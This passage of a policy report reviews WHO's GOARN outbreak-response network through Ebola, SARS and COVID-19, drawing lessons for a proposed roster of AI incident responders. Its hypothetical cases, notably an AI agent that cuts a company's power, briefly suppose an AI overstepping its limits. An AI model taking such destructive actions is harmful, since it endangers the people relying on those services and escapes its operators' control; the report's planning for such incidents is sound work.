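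WHO's *Ebola virus disease* (2018) reported 39 cases in the outbreak by 13 May, three of them in health workers, and 19 deaths. Then a laboratory confirmed a case in Mbandaka, a river port with nearly 1.2 million people according to *DR Congo* (2018). Between 14 and 18 May, WHO raised its response from grade 2 to grade 3, the highest on its scale.

WHO's expert committee met on 18 May and advised that the outbreak did not yet qualify as an international emergency. The extra offer of assistance in Article 13 therefore did not apply, and WHO could still send GOARN experts only if the government requested them.

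It is hard to establish when the first of those experts arrived. In mid-May, WHO was sending around 30 experts of its own but still described support through GOARN as "forthcoming" (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, *WHO concerned as one Ebola case confirmed in urban area*, 2018). The first GOARN experts therefore probably arrived more than a week after the alert, and about two weeks or more after the province's first report.

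After landing in the country, an expert still had to fly from Kinshasa to Mbandaka and then travel to Bikoro, which took at least three hours by motorbike or 12 by car. A regular helicopter link between Mbandaka and Bikoro had started on 8 May and must have saved the response a lot of time.

The first outsiders to help came outside GOARN's procedure. WHO's *New Ebola outbreak declared* reports that a joint team from WHO, Médecins Sans Frontières and the provincial health division left for Bikoro on the day of the declaration. Médecins Sans Frontières belongs to GOARN but did not need to wait for a request to reach its focal point. Similarly, in Gulu in 2000, WHO's country office had someone there five days before the formal request. A lending network should be judged mainly on what it adds from the second week onwards, because people already in the country will nearly always arrive first.

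### What partners are allowed to know

GOARN sorts its information into three classes. Anyone can see public information, such as WHO's published outbreak news. Restricted information is for partners, who need it to prepare but should not make it public. Confidential information includes what WHO shares with governments under the IHR, and partners have no special right to see it.

Notices in the middle class, restricted, can leak. The manual marks the preliminary call of 11 May 2018 as restricted, but the Portuguese Red Cross posted it on a public website. The leak did little harm because the ministry had declared the outbreak three days earlier. Still, a government that wants to ask for help quietly should assume that a notice sent to several hundred institutions will become public.

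Partners used to hear about outbreaks earlier, because WHO sent a weekly Outbreak Verification List to its own staff, UN agencies, national health authorities, laboratories, training programmes and charities. Many GOARN partners subscribed, so their focal points could follow an outbreak as it developed and have some idea who might be needed before anyone asked.

WHO discontinued the list because of the revised IHR, which took effect in 2007. Under Article 11, WHO may use what a state reports for checking, assessing and assisting, but it generally may not share the information, even with other states, without the reporting state's agreement. The exceptions include a declared emergency, confirmed international spread, and evidence that the state cannot contain the disease by itself. Sending the same details to universities every week would have been hard to reconcile with these rules.

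The restriction covers what states report, so WHO could perhaps have kept a list of rumours from the press. That would have been much less useful, because anyone can read the press, and the old list was valuable because WHO had looked into the reports.

Ending the list was probably still the right decision. A government that expects its report to reach hundreds of institutions within a week has a good reason to delay reporting, and a late report does more harm than a late alert to partners. But focal points now have less warning and have to find people faster. To make up for some of this, the operational support team set up a website where partners can see alerts, requests for assistance and details of who is going where, as far as WHO is free to share them.

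### Where the time goes

The coordinator can usually tell where a slow deployment has stalled by checking which step happened last. People outside the process see only that the experts have not arrived, whatever the cause.

| What is holding things up | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The state has not asked | Partners have an alert or a preliminary call, but no request for assistance |
| WHO's offices have not cleared the request | The state has asked, but partners have received nothing |
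| Employers will not release their staff | Focal points read the request and upload nobody, or offer two weeks when the request asks for six |
| The offers are unsuitable | The platform has plenty of CVs, but few candidates survive the screening |
| The country office or ministry has not decided | Candidates have passed the technical review and heard nothing |
| Medical, training or security clearance is missing | The expert has a confirmation email but no permission to travel |
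| The visa has not come | The contract is ready, but nobody can fix a flight date |
| Transport inside the country is poor | Experts are in the capital and the patients are somewhere else |

A request may bring in few good candidates because the network lacks the skill, or because managers won't release the many suitable people it has. These causes are easy to confuse, but recruiting new partners helps with a shortage of skill and does little about reluctant managers. The coordinator can find out which cause applies by asking focal points why they offered nobody, and should record the answers.

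Preparation can shorten several of the delays. Employers can agree in advance to release staff, as the CDC's managers do, and experts can finish their training before anyone needs them. A government could also promise quick visas for responders. A roster for AI incidents would need all of this and also an agreement with the developer about access to its records.

The state's own hesitation is different, because Article 13 leaves the decision about outside help to the state. The preliminary call is still useful, because partners can look for people while the ministry decides. If the ministry takes five days, the request can go out with candidates already waiting. The partners lose a few hours of work if the ministry decides that it does not need them.

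## What the network did in SARS and COVID-19

SARS in 2003 and COVID-19 from 2020 were both new diseases, caused by related viruses, that spread between countries along air routes. GOARN coped much better with SARS. It sent more than a hundred people to a few places in Asia in about four months, and the outbreak ended. During COVID-19 it sent 249 people to 46 countries in just over three years. The viruses differed, and unlike in 2003, the partner institutions needed their experts at home in 2020.

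### From Foshan to containment

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) is a form of pneumonia that killed nearly one in ten known patients. The first known case occurred on 16 November 2002 in Foshan, a city in Guangdong province in southern China.

WHO had a hint of the outbreak within weeks. In late November, the Canadian-built system that searches the news for rumours of disease picked up reports of influenza in mainland China. WHO asked the Chinese authorities about them on 5 and 11 December and got a detailed reply on 12 December, as Heymann and Rodier recount in *Global Surveillance, National Surveillance, and SARS* (2004). The authorities reported that all but one of the 23 influenza viruses they had examined were type B, and that the number of cases was normal for the season. This may well have been accurate, but Guangdong seems to have had a SARS outbreak at the same time, which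 the reply didn't cover.

On 23 January 2003, health officials in Guangdong wrote a report warning the province's hospitals about an unusual pneumonia. *Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2004), by the US congressional audit agency GAO, found that the warning reached neither WHO nor the authorities in neighbouring Hong Kong. Chinese rules treated information on widespread epidemics as highly classified, and the provincial officials said only the health ministry could share it abroad.

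The ministry first told WHO about the outbreak on 11 February, reporting about 300 cases and five deaths. Ten days later, a doctor who had treated patients in Guangdong checked into a hotel in Hong Kong, already ill. He infected at least a dozen guests and visitors on the ninth floor. They took the virus to Hanoi, Singapore, Toronto and several Hong Kong hospitals.

Carlo Urbani, an epidemiologist in WHO's Hanoi office, examined one of these guests and alerted the regional office on 28 February. (He caught the disease and died on 29 March.) WHO issued a global alert on 12 March and sent an emergency alert to GOARN's partners the next day. On 15 March it named the disease, published the first case definition and warned travellers. GOARN teams had reached all the main outbreak sites by 20 March, according to WHO's *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003).

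Viet Nam stopped its outbreak first, on 28 April. WHO declared SARS contained worldwide on 5 July. In the final count, the disease had infected 8,098 people and killed 774.

### What the field teams did

In Hanoi, a WHO team reached the private French Hospital on 8 March, four days before the global alert. WHO's epidemiologists later found that 63% of the patients were health workers and that every case traced back to the man Urbani had examined. Contact tracing is much easier when an outbreak has one source and centres on one hospital. Viet Nam's government also asked for help quickly and supported the people who came.

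Hong Kong had strong hospitals and laboratories and needed narrower help. At the end of March, many residents of one building in the Amoy Gardens housing estate fell ill at almost the same time, which suggested that something in the building was spreading the virus. WHO sent a team of four that included environmental engineers.

Singapore received at most five GOARN deployments for SARS, since Salmon and Effler's records show only five there between 2000 and 2024. The government used its own soldiers to help trace contacts and enforce quarantine.

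In mainland China, the teams mostly reviewed records and advised officials. Senior epidemiologists from the CDC joined one team that met health workers in the affected provinces. The team recommended better infection control in hospitals, quarantine strategies, and free care for anyone with suspected SARS. Free care also helps control the disease, since people who fear the bill may stay at home and infect their families.

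Taiwan did not fit the procedure because it is not a member of WHO. When it asked WHO for help in March, WHO passed the request to the CDC, which sent 30 experts between March and July. They found that Taiwan classified cases slowly and had a growing backlog. On their advice, Taiwan sorted patients into "suspect" and "probable" cases, so that hospitals could isolate someone before a panel had settled the diagnosis. WHO sent its own team on 3 May, when Taiwan already had 100 probable cases. A roster that responds only to requests from recognised states will face the same difficulty, and it helps to have a member that can send experts independently.

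### How many people went

The published counts look incompatible, partly because WHO's regional office in Manila hired its own experts in addition to those who came through GOARN. A chapter by WHO staff in *Learning from SARS* (2004), the Institute of Medicine's record of a workshop, covers these regional hires. The workshop summary counts teams rather than individual experts.

| Account | Count | What it covers |
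|---|---|---|
| GAO | 115 specialists, plus 80 | GOARN experts from 26 institutions in 17 countries, plus experts sent through the regional office |
| WHO staff, in Institute of Medicine | 116 consultants | Experts hired by the regional office |
| Workshop summary, in Institute of Medicine | More than 60 teams | Teams recruited by GOARN, including 84 CDC staff |
| Salmon and Effler | 78 deployments | GOARN's database, for China, Singapore and Viet Nam |

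The figure of 60 teams is the easiest to explain, because the summary probably credits GOARN with all the people that WHO sent. The 115 people alone would average fewer than two per team. Adding the 80 regional experts brings the average to about three, close to the four who went to Hong Kong.

The gap between 115 and 78 is more serious. About two-thirds of GAO's 115 came from the CDC, or roughly 77 people, but Salmon and Effler list only 38 CDC deployments for all the region's operations over 24 years. Even if GAO's figure included the 30 experts who went to Taiwan, about 47 would remain, which is still more than 38. The database must be missing many Americans from 2003, which fits its compilers' warning that the early records may be incomplete.

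So 115 is the better figure for GOARN's contribution to the SARS response, and around 200 for everyone WHO sent. The CDC's share of GOARN's work in the region must also be well above what the database shows. Other details in the records are unreliable too. WHO's online timeline and the database both list 78 experts for SARS, but the timeline puts the number from within the region at 30 and the database puts it at 22.

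The database still gives a rough idea of where people went. Subtracting the other recorded operations leaves at most 42 deployments for China, 33 for Viet Nam and five for Singapore. These add up to 80, only two more than the total. Hong Kong has no separate entry, so deployments there are either counted under China or missing from the database.

According to GAO, once WHO had a request, its headquarters and regional office processed contracts and got teams into the field within 48 hours.

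### Eleven laboratories and a secure website

Much of the most admired work required no travel. On 17 March WHO set up three "virtual networks", one of laboratories, one of clinicians and one of epidemiologists, which worked through secure websites and teleconferences.

The laboratory network had 11 members in nine countries, though GAO counts 13, perhaps because two joined later. WHO modelled it on its global influenza network and used some of the same laboratories, which saved time finding members and agreeing how to work together. The laboratories held a conference call every day and posted preliminary results that they would normally keep to themselves until publication.

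The laboratories first had to rule out influenza, which many people feared was the cause. The influenza laboratories had begun testing samples from a patient in Hanoi in February and found no influenza virus in those or later samples. Other laboratories tried to grow whatever pathogen the samples contained. Laboratories in Hong Kong, Germany and the United States isolated an apparently new coronavirus at almost the same time, as LeDuc and Barry recount in *SARS, the First Pandemic of the 21st Century* (2004).

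Finding a virus in a patient does not prove that it made the patient ill. The CDC's laboratory therefore tested samples from other people with SARS for the virus's genetic sequence and for signs of an immune response to it in their blood. Some researchers had found other microbes in SARS patients, including a bacterium called *Chlamydia*. Comparing results from several countries every day must have made it easier to tell the microbe that caused SARS from those that were merely present.

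By 27 March, results from several laboratories pointed to the coronavirus. On 16 April, a month after the work began, the network announced that it had conclusively identified the cause. It sequenced the virus's complete genome soon afterwards.

Chinese military researchers identified a coronavirus as a possible cause of SARS in early March, before the network existed. One of the scientists involved told GAO that they had been instructed to defer to the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention, which wrongly announced that the cause was *Chlamydia*. They were also not allowed to tell WHO directly. The network's main advantage was that its members could share their findings, but China did not join until 28 March.

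The clinical network brought together more than 50 doctors from 14 countries, who helped define a case of SARS and wrote guidance on protecting hospital staff. The third network, of 32 epidemiologists from 11 institutions, studied how the disease spread. Their work contributed to more than 20 sets of guidelines on WHO's website, where hospitals that no field team visited could read them.

This is probably the best precedent for remote assistance in an AI incident, though it worked only because the laboratories had samples to test.

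### Getting into China

The International Health Regulations then required states to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO could not force China to report SARS or to admit a team.

China asked for help fairly early, on 10 March, when the health ministry requested technical and laboratory support to find the cause of the Guangdong outbreak. But the WHO team did not get permission to go to Guangdong until 2 April, 23 days after the request and 50 days after the ministry's first report. In the meantime the team worked in Beijing, where it reviewed the records of the ten cases the city had reported by then. It also compared data from Guangdong with the definition of SARS and concluded by 26 March that the early cases there were most likely SARS.

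The team reached Guangdong on 3 April. WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* reported that it received full access to every site, institute and hospital it asked for. In *Role of China in the Quest to Define and Control Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, Breiman, Evans and colleagues (2003) give the members' own account. The team saw detailed forms on patients' symptoms and activities, and confirmed that the cases since November matched SARS elsewhere. Local officials said that samples from many patients were in storage awaiting tests. The team had good access for a short visit, but it had to take the officials' word about the samples.

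The team's work was harder in Beijing. On 3 April the health minister announced that the outbreak was under control and that Beijing had 12 cases. A doctor at a military hospital then wrote to a news magazine that the military hospitals alone had far more. On 9 April PBS NewsHour (2003) reported that WHO was still waiting for permission to visit Beijing's hospitals. WHO's representative in China, Henk Bekedam, said it was "very difficult" to know whether the government was telling the team everything.

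The authorities let the team into military hospitals on 15 April but did not authorise it to report what it found there. The team held a news conference the next day. Beijing's official count was 37 cases, but VOA's *China Not Reporting All SARS Cases, Charges WHO* (2003) reported that Alan Schnur, a member of the team, put the true number at perhaps 100 to 200. Another member, Wolfgang Preiser, explained in PBS NewsHour's *SARS in Beijing Worse Than Chinese Officials Reported* (2003) that the military had its own reporting system, which was not linked to the city's. Lawrence Journal-World's *Health experts say China underreporting SARS cases* reported that Bekedam had told the government that the international community "does not trust your figures".

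Giving a range for the whole city was a clever way to warn people that the official figure was badly wrong without publishing any particular hospital's records.

On 20 April the government announced 339 previously undisclosed cases. The health minister and the mayor of Beijing lost their posts, and a vice-premier took over the ministry. Cooperation then improved a lot. WHO experts visited hospitals in Shanghai and examined how the city traced contacts, and in mid-May a joint team from WHO and the ministry went to Hebei, the province around Beijing.

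The policy changed four days after the news conference, but the team was not the only source of pressure. The American ambassador had been pressing for openness since March, the foreign press was covering the story heavily, and the doctor's letter was already public. China's leaders cited the growing number of cases and the damage to travel and trade. The team's complaint probably carried extra weight because its members had been inside the hospitals, which made them harder to dismiss than a newspaper.

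Speaking out was risky because the team needed the government's consent to stay. The terms of reference for an AI response team should specify whether its members may warn the public if the host or the developer is giving out false figures.

### How much credit GOARN can claim

National authorities did most of the work that ended SARS by isolating patients and tracing and quarantining their contacts. WHO staff writing for the Institute of Medicine acknowledge this, and describe WHO's role as encouraging and coordinating the response.

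Guangdong is the strongest evidence against giving GOARN too much credit. SARS cases there peaked in mid-February and fell every week through May, but the WHO team did not arrive until April. Breiman and colleagues thought that earlier hospital admission and stricter infection control in hospitals had probably helped a lot. They could not rule out that part of the population already had some immunity.

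Beijing had the largest SARS outbreak, with 2,521 probable cases. At its height in late April, hospitals were admitting more than 100 SARS patients a day (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2004, *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome, Beijing, 2003*). The city sent patients to designated SARS hospitals and quarantined contacts on a scale that no visiting team could have organised.

SARS was also easier to contain because people passed it on mainly when they were visibly ill. Infected people without symptoms rarely spread it, if ever, so a hospital could break the chain of transmission by isolating patients promptly. Participants in the Institute of Medicine workshop thought quarantine had worked in China and Toronto largely because the virus was not very contagious. COVID-19 often spreads before people feel ill, so the same measures catch many of them too late.

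WHO's strongest claim to have helped contain SARS is its mid-March alert. On 15 March, Singapore told WHO that a doctor with symptoms of the disease was flying home from New York. WHO identified the flight, and the German authorities isolated him and two relatives at a stopover in Frankfurt. The disease did not spread from them in Germany. In other countries, hospital staff said the alert was one reason they recognised their first cases quickly.

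WHO wrote that every country with imported cases after the alert had prevented or tightly limited further spread, except for provinces in China. WHO was assessing its own work in May 2003, before the outbreak was over, and the exception is large. But the alert clearly helped some countries, and it drew on what WHO's people in Hanoi, Hong Kong and Beijing were seeing. Their information may have prevented more cases than their advice to the hospitals they visited.

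The laboratory network's contribution to containment is less clear. Isolation and contact tracing did not require knowing which virus caused SARS, and the early tests were unreliable in the first days of illness, when doctors most needed them. Identifying the virus would have mattered much more if the outbreak had lasted another year.

People often cite Viet Nam as an example of what early cooperation can achieve. GAO wrote that its cooperation "may have contributed" to a milder outbreak, and one can infer little more from a country with a single source of infection. Nobody has produced a credible estimate of how many cases GOARN's teams prevented.

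### Two more missions to China

WHO returned to China 17 years later. In *Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network deployments during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Salmon, Brinkwirth and colleagues (2024) count 19 GOARN deployments to the country in support of two joint missions by WHO and the Chinese government. The first, in February 2020, studied the response to the new virus and visited Wuhan, where the outbreak had begun. The second, in January and February 2021, studied the virus's origin.

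In a joint mission, foreign and Chinese experts work as one team and write one report. The 2021 mission had 17 members from each side. Under GOARN's usual procedure, China would have had a say in choosing the foreign members as well as its own. Salmon and colleagues do not describe how members were chosen for either mission.

The first mission studied an epidemic in progress, and its report drew on figures for more than 55,000 laboratory-confirmed cases. The second needed older and more detailed records. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member, told Reuters that the team had asked for raw patient data on 174 cases from December 2019 and received only a summary. Peter Daszak, who led the group working on animals and the environment, publicly disagreed and said his Chinese counterparts had shared important new data. When the report came out in March 2021, WHO's director-general told member states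 that the team had found it difficult to get raw data.

The original records are much more useful to an investigator than a summary, which covers only the questions its compilers thought of or were willing to answer. With the records, the investigator can check whether two early patients lived on the same street or whether someone fell ill before the supposed first case.

When the 2021 mission took place, the revised health regulations had been in force for over 13 years, but they still gave a team no right to see a country's records. The mission also had to agree on its report with the host country, whereas the 2003 team could call a news conference and contradict the official case count.

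### Few people, long stays

GOARN made 249 deployments for COVID-19 between January 2020 and early May 2023, or about six a month, compared with about 30 a month during SARS. Longer COVID-19 deployments made up for some of the difference.

The Western Pacific received 89 of these missions, carried out by 72 people in 12 countries and areas. Papua New Guinea, the Philippines and China received 70 of them. The missions totalled 4,558 days, so on an average day GOARN had fewer than four people working on COVID-19 in a region of 1.9 billion people.

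GOARN's deployments to the region fell from 24 in the first quarter of 2020 to two in the second, just as the pandemic took hold. Governments closed their borders, airlines cancelled flights, visas took longer, and quarantine rules kept changing. Some experts tested positive shortly before they were due to leave. WHO also had to tell focal points that deployments were still possible, because some had assumed they were not.

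The median mission lasted 36 days, and the longest 139. The longer stays made missions more useful because experts had time to understand the place and earn their colleagues' trust, but they also ruled out many experts who could not be away for that long.

### When every lender needs its own experts

The CDC could send dozens of people to Asia in 2003 because the United States had few SARS cases. A senior CDC official told GAO that the agency might not have been able to spare so many if there had been more cases at home.

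Even so, the network was at its limit with large outbreaks in only a handful of places. WHO officials in China could not get enough experienced epidemiologists or specialists in hospital infection control through GOARN, and had to look elsewhere. Some partners complained that WHO headquarters, the regional office and the country offices were sending them poorly coordinated requests.

COVID-19 reached nearly all the partners at roughly the same time. Senior experts who would normally have gone abroad stayed to run the response at home, and WHO had to send some people with very little international field experience. (The Ebola epidemic in West Africa also ran short of responders, but most of the lenders then had no outbreak at home.)

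The quality of the offers fell too. Salmon and colleagues report that many candidates did not meet the minimum requirements, such as having worked in an international outbreak team. They suggest that junior staff were eager for the experience, and focal points may also have put forward whoever was left once senior people were busy. WHO had to read more CVs even though there were fewer people it could send. The account is based on GOARN's own staff and their debriefings with experts. It includes no figures for rejected offers or unfilled requests, so the size of the shortage is unknown.

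Partners can easily lend experts as long as they don't all need help at once, as they do in a pandemic. Recruiting more partners does little for a pandemic if the new ones are as busy as the old. People whose regular job is to work abroad are more useful, and institutions with an international mandate found it easier to offer experts during COVID-19.

A roster of AI specialists could face either situation. If one company has set up its AI agent badly, specialists elsewhere will be free to help. But if the fault is in a model that thousands of companies use, every government will want its own specialists at the same time. A roster meant for the second kind of incident needs at least a few people with no duties in their own countries.

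Senior experts who cannot leave a national response for six weeks may still be able to support a deployed team through daily calls. When GOARN sent two experts to Micronesia and the Marshall Islands, a third with long field experience advised them remotely. Salmon and colleagues recommend doing this more often, particularly to support less experienced responders, but they describe only this case and do not assess how well it worked.

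GOARN tried a different order during a measles outbreak in Mongolia in 2025, when, according to WHO, it began with remote help on treating patients and then provided targeted support inside the country. Starting remotely gets advice to the hospital while the visa and contract are still being processed. By the time anyone travels, the local doctors should also know better what they need a visitor for.

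## What the network did in Ebola outbreaks

GOARN has sent people to Ebola outbreaks since its first year, with very uneven results. It helped end the outbreak in Gulu, Uganda, in about five months. In 2014 it sent a large team to West Africa, scaled the mission down in May, and then had to return to an epidemic that eventually killed more than 11,000 people. WHO rebuilt its emergency work afterwards, and several outbreaks since 2018 have tested the changes.

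Ebola spreads through contact with the body fluids of people who are ill or have died of it, so relatives and nurses are at the greatest risk. Stopping an outbreak takes isolation beds and safe burials, and families have to trust the responders enough to accept both.

### A field laboratory in Gulu

Ebola starts with fever, headache and muscle pain, as malaria often does. Without a test, a doctor must either send a possible Ebola patient home or put a possible malaria patient in a ward where others have Ebola. In October 2000, doctors in Gulu had to wait for results from South Africa. The CDC then set up a field laboratory at a local hospital, which returned results in a day or two. A quick negative result also freed a bed and saved contact tracers a day's work.

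The outbreak ended in February 2001, after 425 people had fallen ill and 224 had died. The 120 international staff were a large team for an outbreak of that size, about 28 for every 100 cases.

Gulu was the largest Ebola outbreak on record until 2014. The two dozen outbreaks before 2014 had together infected about 2,200 people (Honigsbaum, *Between Securitisation and Neglect*, 2017). Most experts therefore believed that Ebola stayed in remote places and that a small skilled team could stop it with basic hygiene and isolation.

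### Leaving West Africa too early

A French laboratory confirmed Ebola in samples from Guinea on 22 March 2014. Two days later, WHO officials counted 111 suspected cases and 79 deaths in a forest region near Sierra Leone and Liberia. WHO sent a team with tests and protective equipment, and by mid-April it was coordinating about 65 foreign experts in Guinea. The number of experts roughly doubled as the disease crossed the borders.

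Then the figures improved. Liberia reported no new cases after 9 April, and Guinea recorded no more than 50 a week in May. A senior Ebola specialist from the CDC went home believing the outbreak had peaked. By mid-May WHO had wound down GOARN's operation, and several charities had moved their staff to other countries.

David Heymann, one of GOARN's architects, later criticised this decision. He told Honigsbaum that GOARN normally stays until 42 days have passed without a case, which is twice the longest incubation period. That May, Heymann himself had told a meeting in London that Ebola was too virulent to keep spreading.

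The 42-day rule would have helped only if WHO had applied it to the whole region. In Liberia, the countdown from 9 April would have ended on 21 May. Two days later, a patient from Sierra Leone arrived at a hospital in northern Liberia and started a second wave (Cooper, Fisher and colleagues, 2016, *Infection prevention and control of the Ebola outbreak in Liberia, 2014–2015*). A countdown for Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea together could not have begun, because Guinea still had cases. An AI response team would need a similar rule that covers every company using the model, since a fault that one company has fixed may still be active in another company's copy.

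GOARN had made 77 deployments to the region by 20 June. The three countries together recorded more than 250 cases in the last week of July. WHO's director-general declared an international emergency on 8 August, 139 days after the laboratory result.

By the end, more than 28,000 people had caught the disease. GOARN sent over 900 experts, about a quarter of everyone it deployed in its first 25 years, but they were a minority of the foreigners who came. Raftery and colleagues put the total at around 2,500 people from 40 organisations, along with 58 foreign medical teams. The African Union sent more than 850 health workers, and a group of West African states sent another 150 (Olu, Petu and colleagues, 2017, *South-South cooperation as a mechanism to strengthen public health services in Africa*). These counts probably overlap. Even 2,500 people is only about nine for every 100 cases, a third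 of the ratio in Gulu.

### What went wrong

The low case counts of April and May were misleading because they left out sick people who stayed away from the treatment units. Many people in the region distrusted foreign health workers, and rumours spread that staff in the units were stealing blood. WHO fieldworkers in Guinea's capital had warned in mid-April that the response needed a "drastic change of course", but officials at WHO headquarters in Geneva paid more attention to the falling numbers.

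The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, which WHO's member states had requested, reported in July 2015. Honigsbaum quotes its finding that responders had not made community engagement a priority. One panel member, the Congolese virologist Jean-Jacques Muyembe, had already shown that such engagement could help. When Ebola broke out in his own country in August 2014, he sent local teams to arrange burials that were safe and followed custom. That outbreak ended within three months, with 66 cases. But the country had decades of experience with the disease, so the comparison with Guinea is a little unfair.

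Politics delayed WHO's declaration of an emergency. Guinea's government was reluctant to admit how bad the outbreak was, and WHO officials worried that an announcement would hurt the country's trade. In June, one of WHO's most senior officials warned the director-general in writing that declaring an emergency "could be seen as a hostile act". The worry about trade had some basis, since other countries did close borders and cancel flights. But WHO had declared an emergency over polio in May, when there were far fewer cases and a long eradication programme was at risk.

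WHO was also short of money. It had roughly halved its budget for outbreaks and crises, from $469 million for 2012–2013 to $228 million for 2014–2015, and because of those cuts it lost people who might have organised a larger response in the spring.

By September 2014, Liberia had far fewer treatment beds than patients, and full units were turning people away. More visiting advisers would not have solved the shortage. An epidemiologist who finds a new case can do little if there is nowhere to take the patient. GOARN mostly lends individual specialists, but a treatment unit needs dozens of nurses and cleaners, with water and electricity, around the clock.

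Governments and charities eventually supplied the beds. They divided the work along old colonial lines, with Britain leading in Sierra Leone, the United States in Liberia and France in Guinea. The British military helped build and staff six treatment centres. African health workers arrived with more relevant experience, and some of the Ugandans and Congolese had treated Ebola before, but problems with medical registration, language and deployment funding delayed them.

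Short stays also caused problems in Liberia. Cooper and colleagues report that experts in preventing hospital infections could rarely stay long, so staff turned over quickly and their training varied. More than 30 organisations were working on infection control, and health workers heard conflicting advice about what to wear.

In September the health ministry set up a task force, with WHO and the CDC in its steering group, and required everyone to use the same instructions. The task force recommended a face shield, gown and gloves for low-risk work and fuller protection for treating Ebola patients. By December its trainers had reached over 4,000 health workers. Liberia's cases had begun to fall in October, before much of this training took place, so the programme probably did more to protect hospitals afterwards than to reduce cases during the epidemic. It seems plausible that one set of instructions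 worked better than thirty, although Cooper worked for the ministry and the account rests partly on its writers' own observations.

### How much of this was GOARN's fault

GOARN had no power to raise the alarm, which was up to WHO's director-general. Honigsbaum also cites the political scientist Adam Kamradt-Scott, who defends the response by pointing out that WHO had sent an average of only two to five experts to earlier Ebola outbreaks. By that standard, 65 people in Guinea within a month was a big response.

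But the average makes the network look smaller than it was. Gulu had 120 international staff, which suggests that GOARN and its partners could provide many more than five people when WHO pressed for them. The initial deployment in 2014 was reasonably fast. The failures came later, when WHO let the team go and then took until August to treat the epidemic as an emergency. GOARN's partners had little say in those decisions, although the CDC and other members shared the mistaken view that the danger had passed.

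By September, the need was also probably too large for any lending network to meet, because no group of universities and health institutes has thousands of nurses to spare.

### What WHO changed

The 2015 panel concluded that WHO had neither the capacity nor the culture to run a full emergency response. A second official committee reviewed the International Health Regulations and decided in 2016 that the rules were mostly sound but that states had failed to carry them out. Several other reviews appeared at about the same time, and Raftery and colleagues find that they broadly agreed on strengthening WHO's emergency work and countries' own health systems.

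In 2016 WHO created its Health Emergencies Programme, which combined the outbreak and disaster staff of its Geneva, regional and country offices under one budget. In 2014 the Africa office had a lot of independence, and critics thought its political appointees had been unwilling to confront governments. WHO also set up a contingency fund to pay for the first weeks of a response, while donors were still deciding whether to contribute.

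GOARN's experts now join an incident management team with set functions, such as laboratory testing and logistics. An expert who arrives in the third week should already have an assigned role and a supervisor who knows about it, which would have helped in Liberia in the summer of 2014.

Emergency medical teams became responsible for providing beds. These teams of doctors, nurses and support staff treat patients and bring their own equipment. WHO had published standards for them in 2013, after many poorly prepared teams went to Haiti following the 2010 earthquake. It began checking teams against the standards after the Ebola epidemic. A type 1 team treats outpatients, type 2 adds surgery and inpatient beds, and type 3 adds intensive care. Specialised teams can join them, for example to treat a dangerous infection.

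A health minister who asks for a type 2 team therefore knows roughly what staff and equipment will arrive. GOARN is less predictable because it sends a different set of individuals for each request. Whoever runs a roster of AI responders would also have to choose between lending advisers and complete teams. An adviser can explain why an AI agent cut the power, but the electricity company may also need people who can run its grid while the agent is switched off.

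The United States and Britain set up their national response teams after the same epidemic. None of these reforms provided money to pay GOARN's partners for their experts' time, so the network was still limited in how many experts it could send and how long they could stay.

### Eastern Congo, 2018 to 2020

The new system's first severe test came in August 2018, when Ebola appeared in North Kivu, a province in eastern Congo where armed groups had been fighting for years. WHO still had people in the country from the outbreak in Équateur that May. Responders now also had a vaccine, which they eventually gave to more than 300,000 people. The outbreak nonetheless lasted nearly two years and killed 2,287 people, by the count in WHO's *Weekly External Situation Report 15* (2026).

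Violence did much to prolong the outbreak. When contact tracers cannot enter a district for several days, the contacts they miss may fall ill at home and infect their families. New cases were rising by October 2018, and WHO (2018) attributed the rise to the difficulties its teams had faced in the preceding weeks. In April 2019 gunmen attacked a hospital in Butembo and killed Richard Mouzoko, a Cameroonian epidemiologist working for WHO.

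The US government withdrew CDC staff from the Beni area early in the outbreak because of the danger. By June 2019, 187 CDC staff had still completed 278 deployments for the Congo outbreaks, according to KFF's *Is The U.S. Stepping Up In The Fight Against Ebola?* Many of them must have worked at some distance from the patients. A lending organization's security rules can keep its most experienced people out of the places that need them, so a coordinator should know those rules before counting on them.

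WHO declared an international emergency in July 2019, almost a year after the outbreak began. The delay mattered less than in 2014, because WHO and its partners already had hundreds of people at work.

Some responders abused the people they had come to help. In 2020, journalists reported that women in the region had accused aid workers of demanding sex in return for jobs. In September 2021, an independent commission appointed by WHO identified 83 alleged perpetrators, 21 of them employed by WHO. Some of the women said the men had raped them. Most of the accused were Congolese on short contracts, but some were foreigners.

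Local people had little protection from such men. A response on this scale hires quickly in a poor area, which gives men who can hand out jobs power over the people who need them. Many of the women did not know where to complain, or feared losing their income if they complained.

WHO apologised, dismissed the accused people it still employed and tightened its vetting. It now checks candidates against ClearCheck, a United Nations database of people with a record of sexual misconduct in the UN system. This helps stop offenders from moving unnoticed between agencies, but it cannot catch those who were never reported or never worked for the UN. GOARN's partners know much more about their own employees' histories, so a network should require partners to disclose past findings of misconduct when they nominate someone.

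Vetting also doesn't help a woman who has a complaint during the mission. In August 2026, more than three months into another large outbreak in the region, the response's plan for preventing sexual abuse was still not final. WHO reported that 396 people had been briefed on the subject across three provinces, and it was still training staff to receive complaints. Given what happened in 2018, the plan and the trained staff should have been ready in the first week.

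### Two small outbreaks in 2025

A nurse died of Ebola in Uganda's national referral hospital on 29 January 2025. Three national laboratories identified Sudan virus, one of the viruses that cause Ebola, and the government declared an outbreak the next day. A Ugandan emergency medical team of 44 people arrived at the hospital within two hours of being sent and was fully operational within 12, according to WHO's *Ready when the call comes*.

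WHO also gives a death rate of 11.1% for this outbreak, compared with 41% to 70% in earlier ones. That rate matches the count on 20 February, when ReliefWeb's *Uganda* (2025) recorded nine confirmed cases and one death. TravelHealthPro's *Ebola disease in Uganda* (2025) gives a final count of 14 confirmed and probable cases with four deaths, or 29%. This is still lower than in earlier outbreaks, but 14 patients are too few to show how much the fast response contributed.

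Congo had another outbreak later that year in Bulape, a rural area of Kasai province, which ran from 4 September to 1 December, with 64 cases and 45 deaths. The UN's *WHO / DRC Ebola Update* (2025) counts 112 WHO experts and frontline responders sent to support the health ministry, nearly two for every case. They brought over 150 tons of supplies, and the response opened a 32-bed treatment centre. WHO recorded no new cases after 25 September, three weeks after the declaration.

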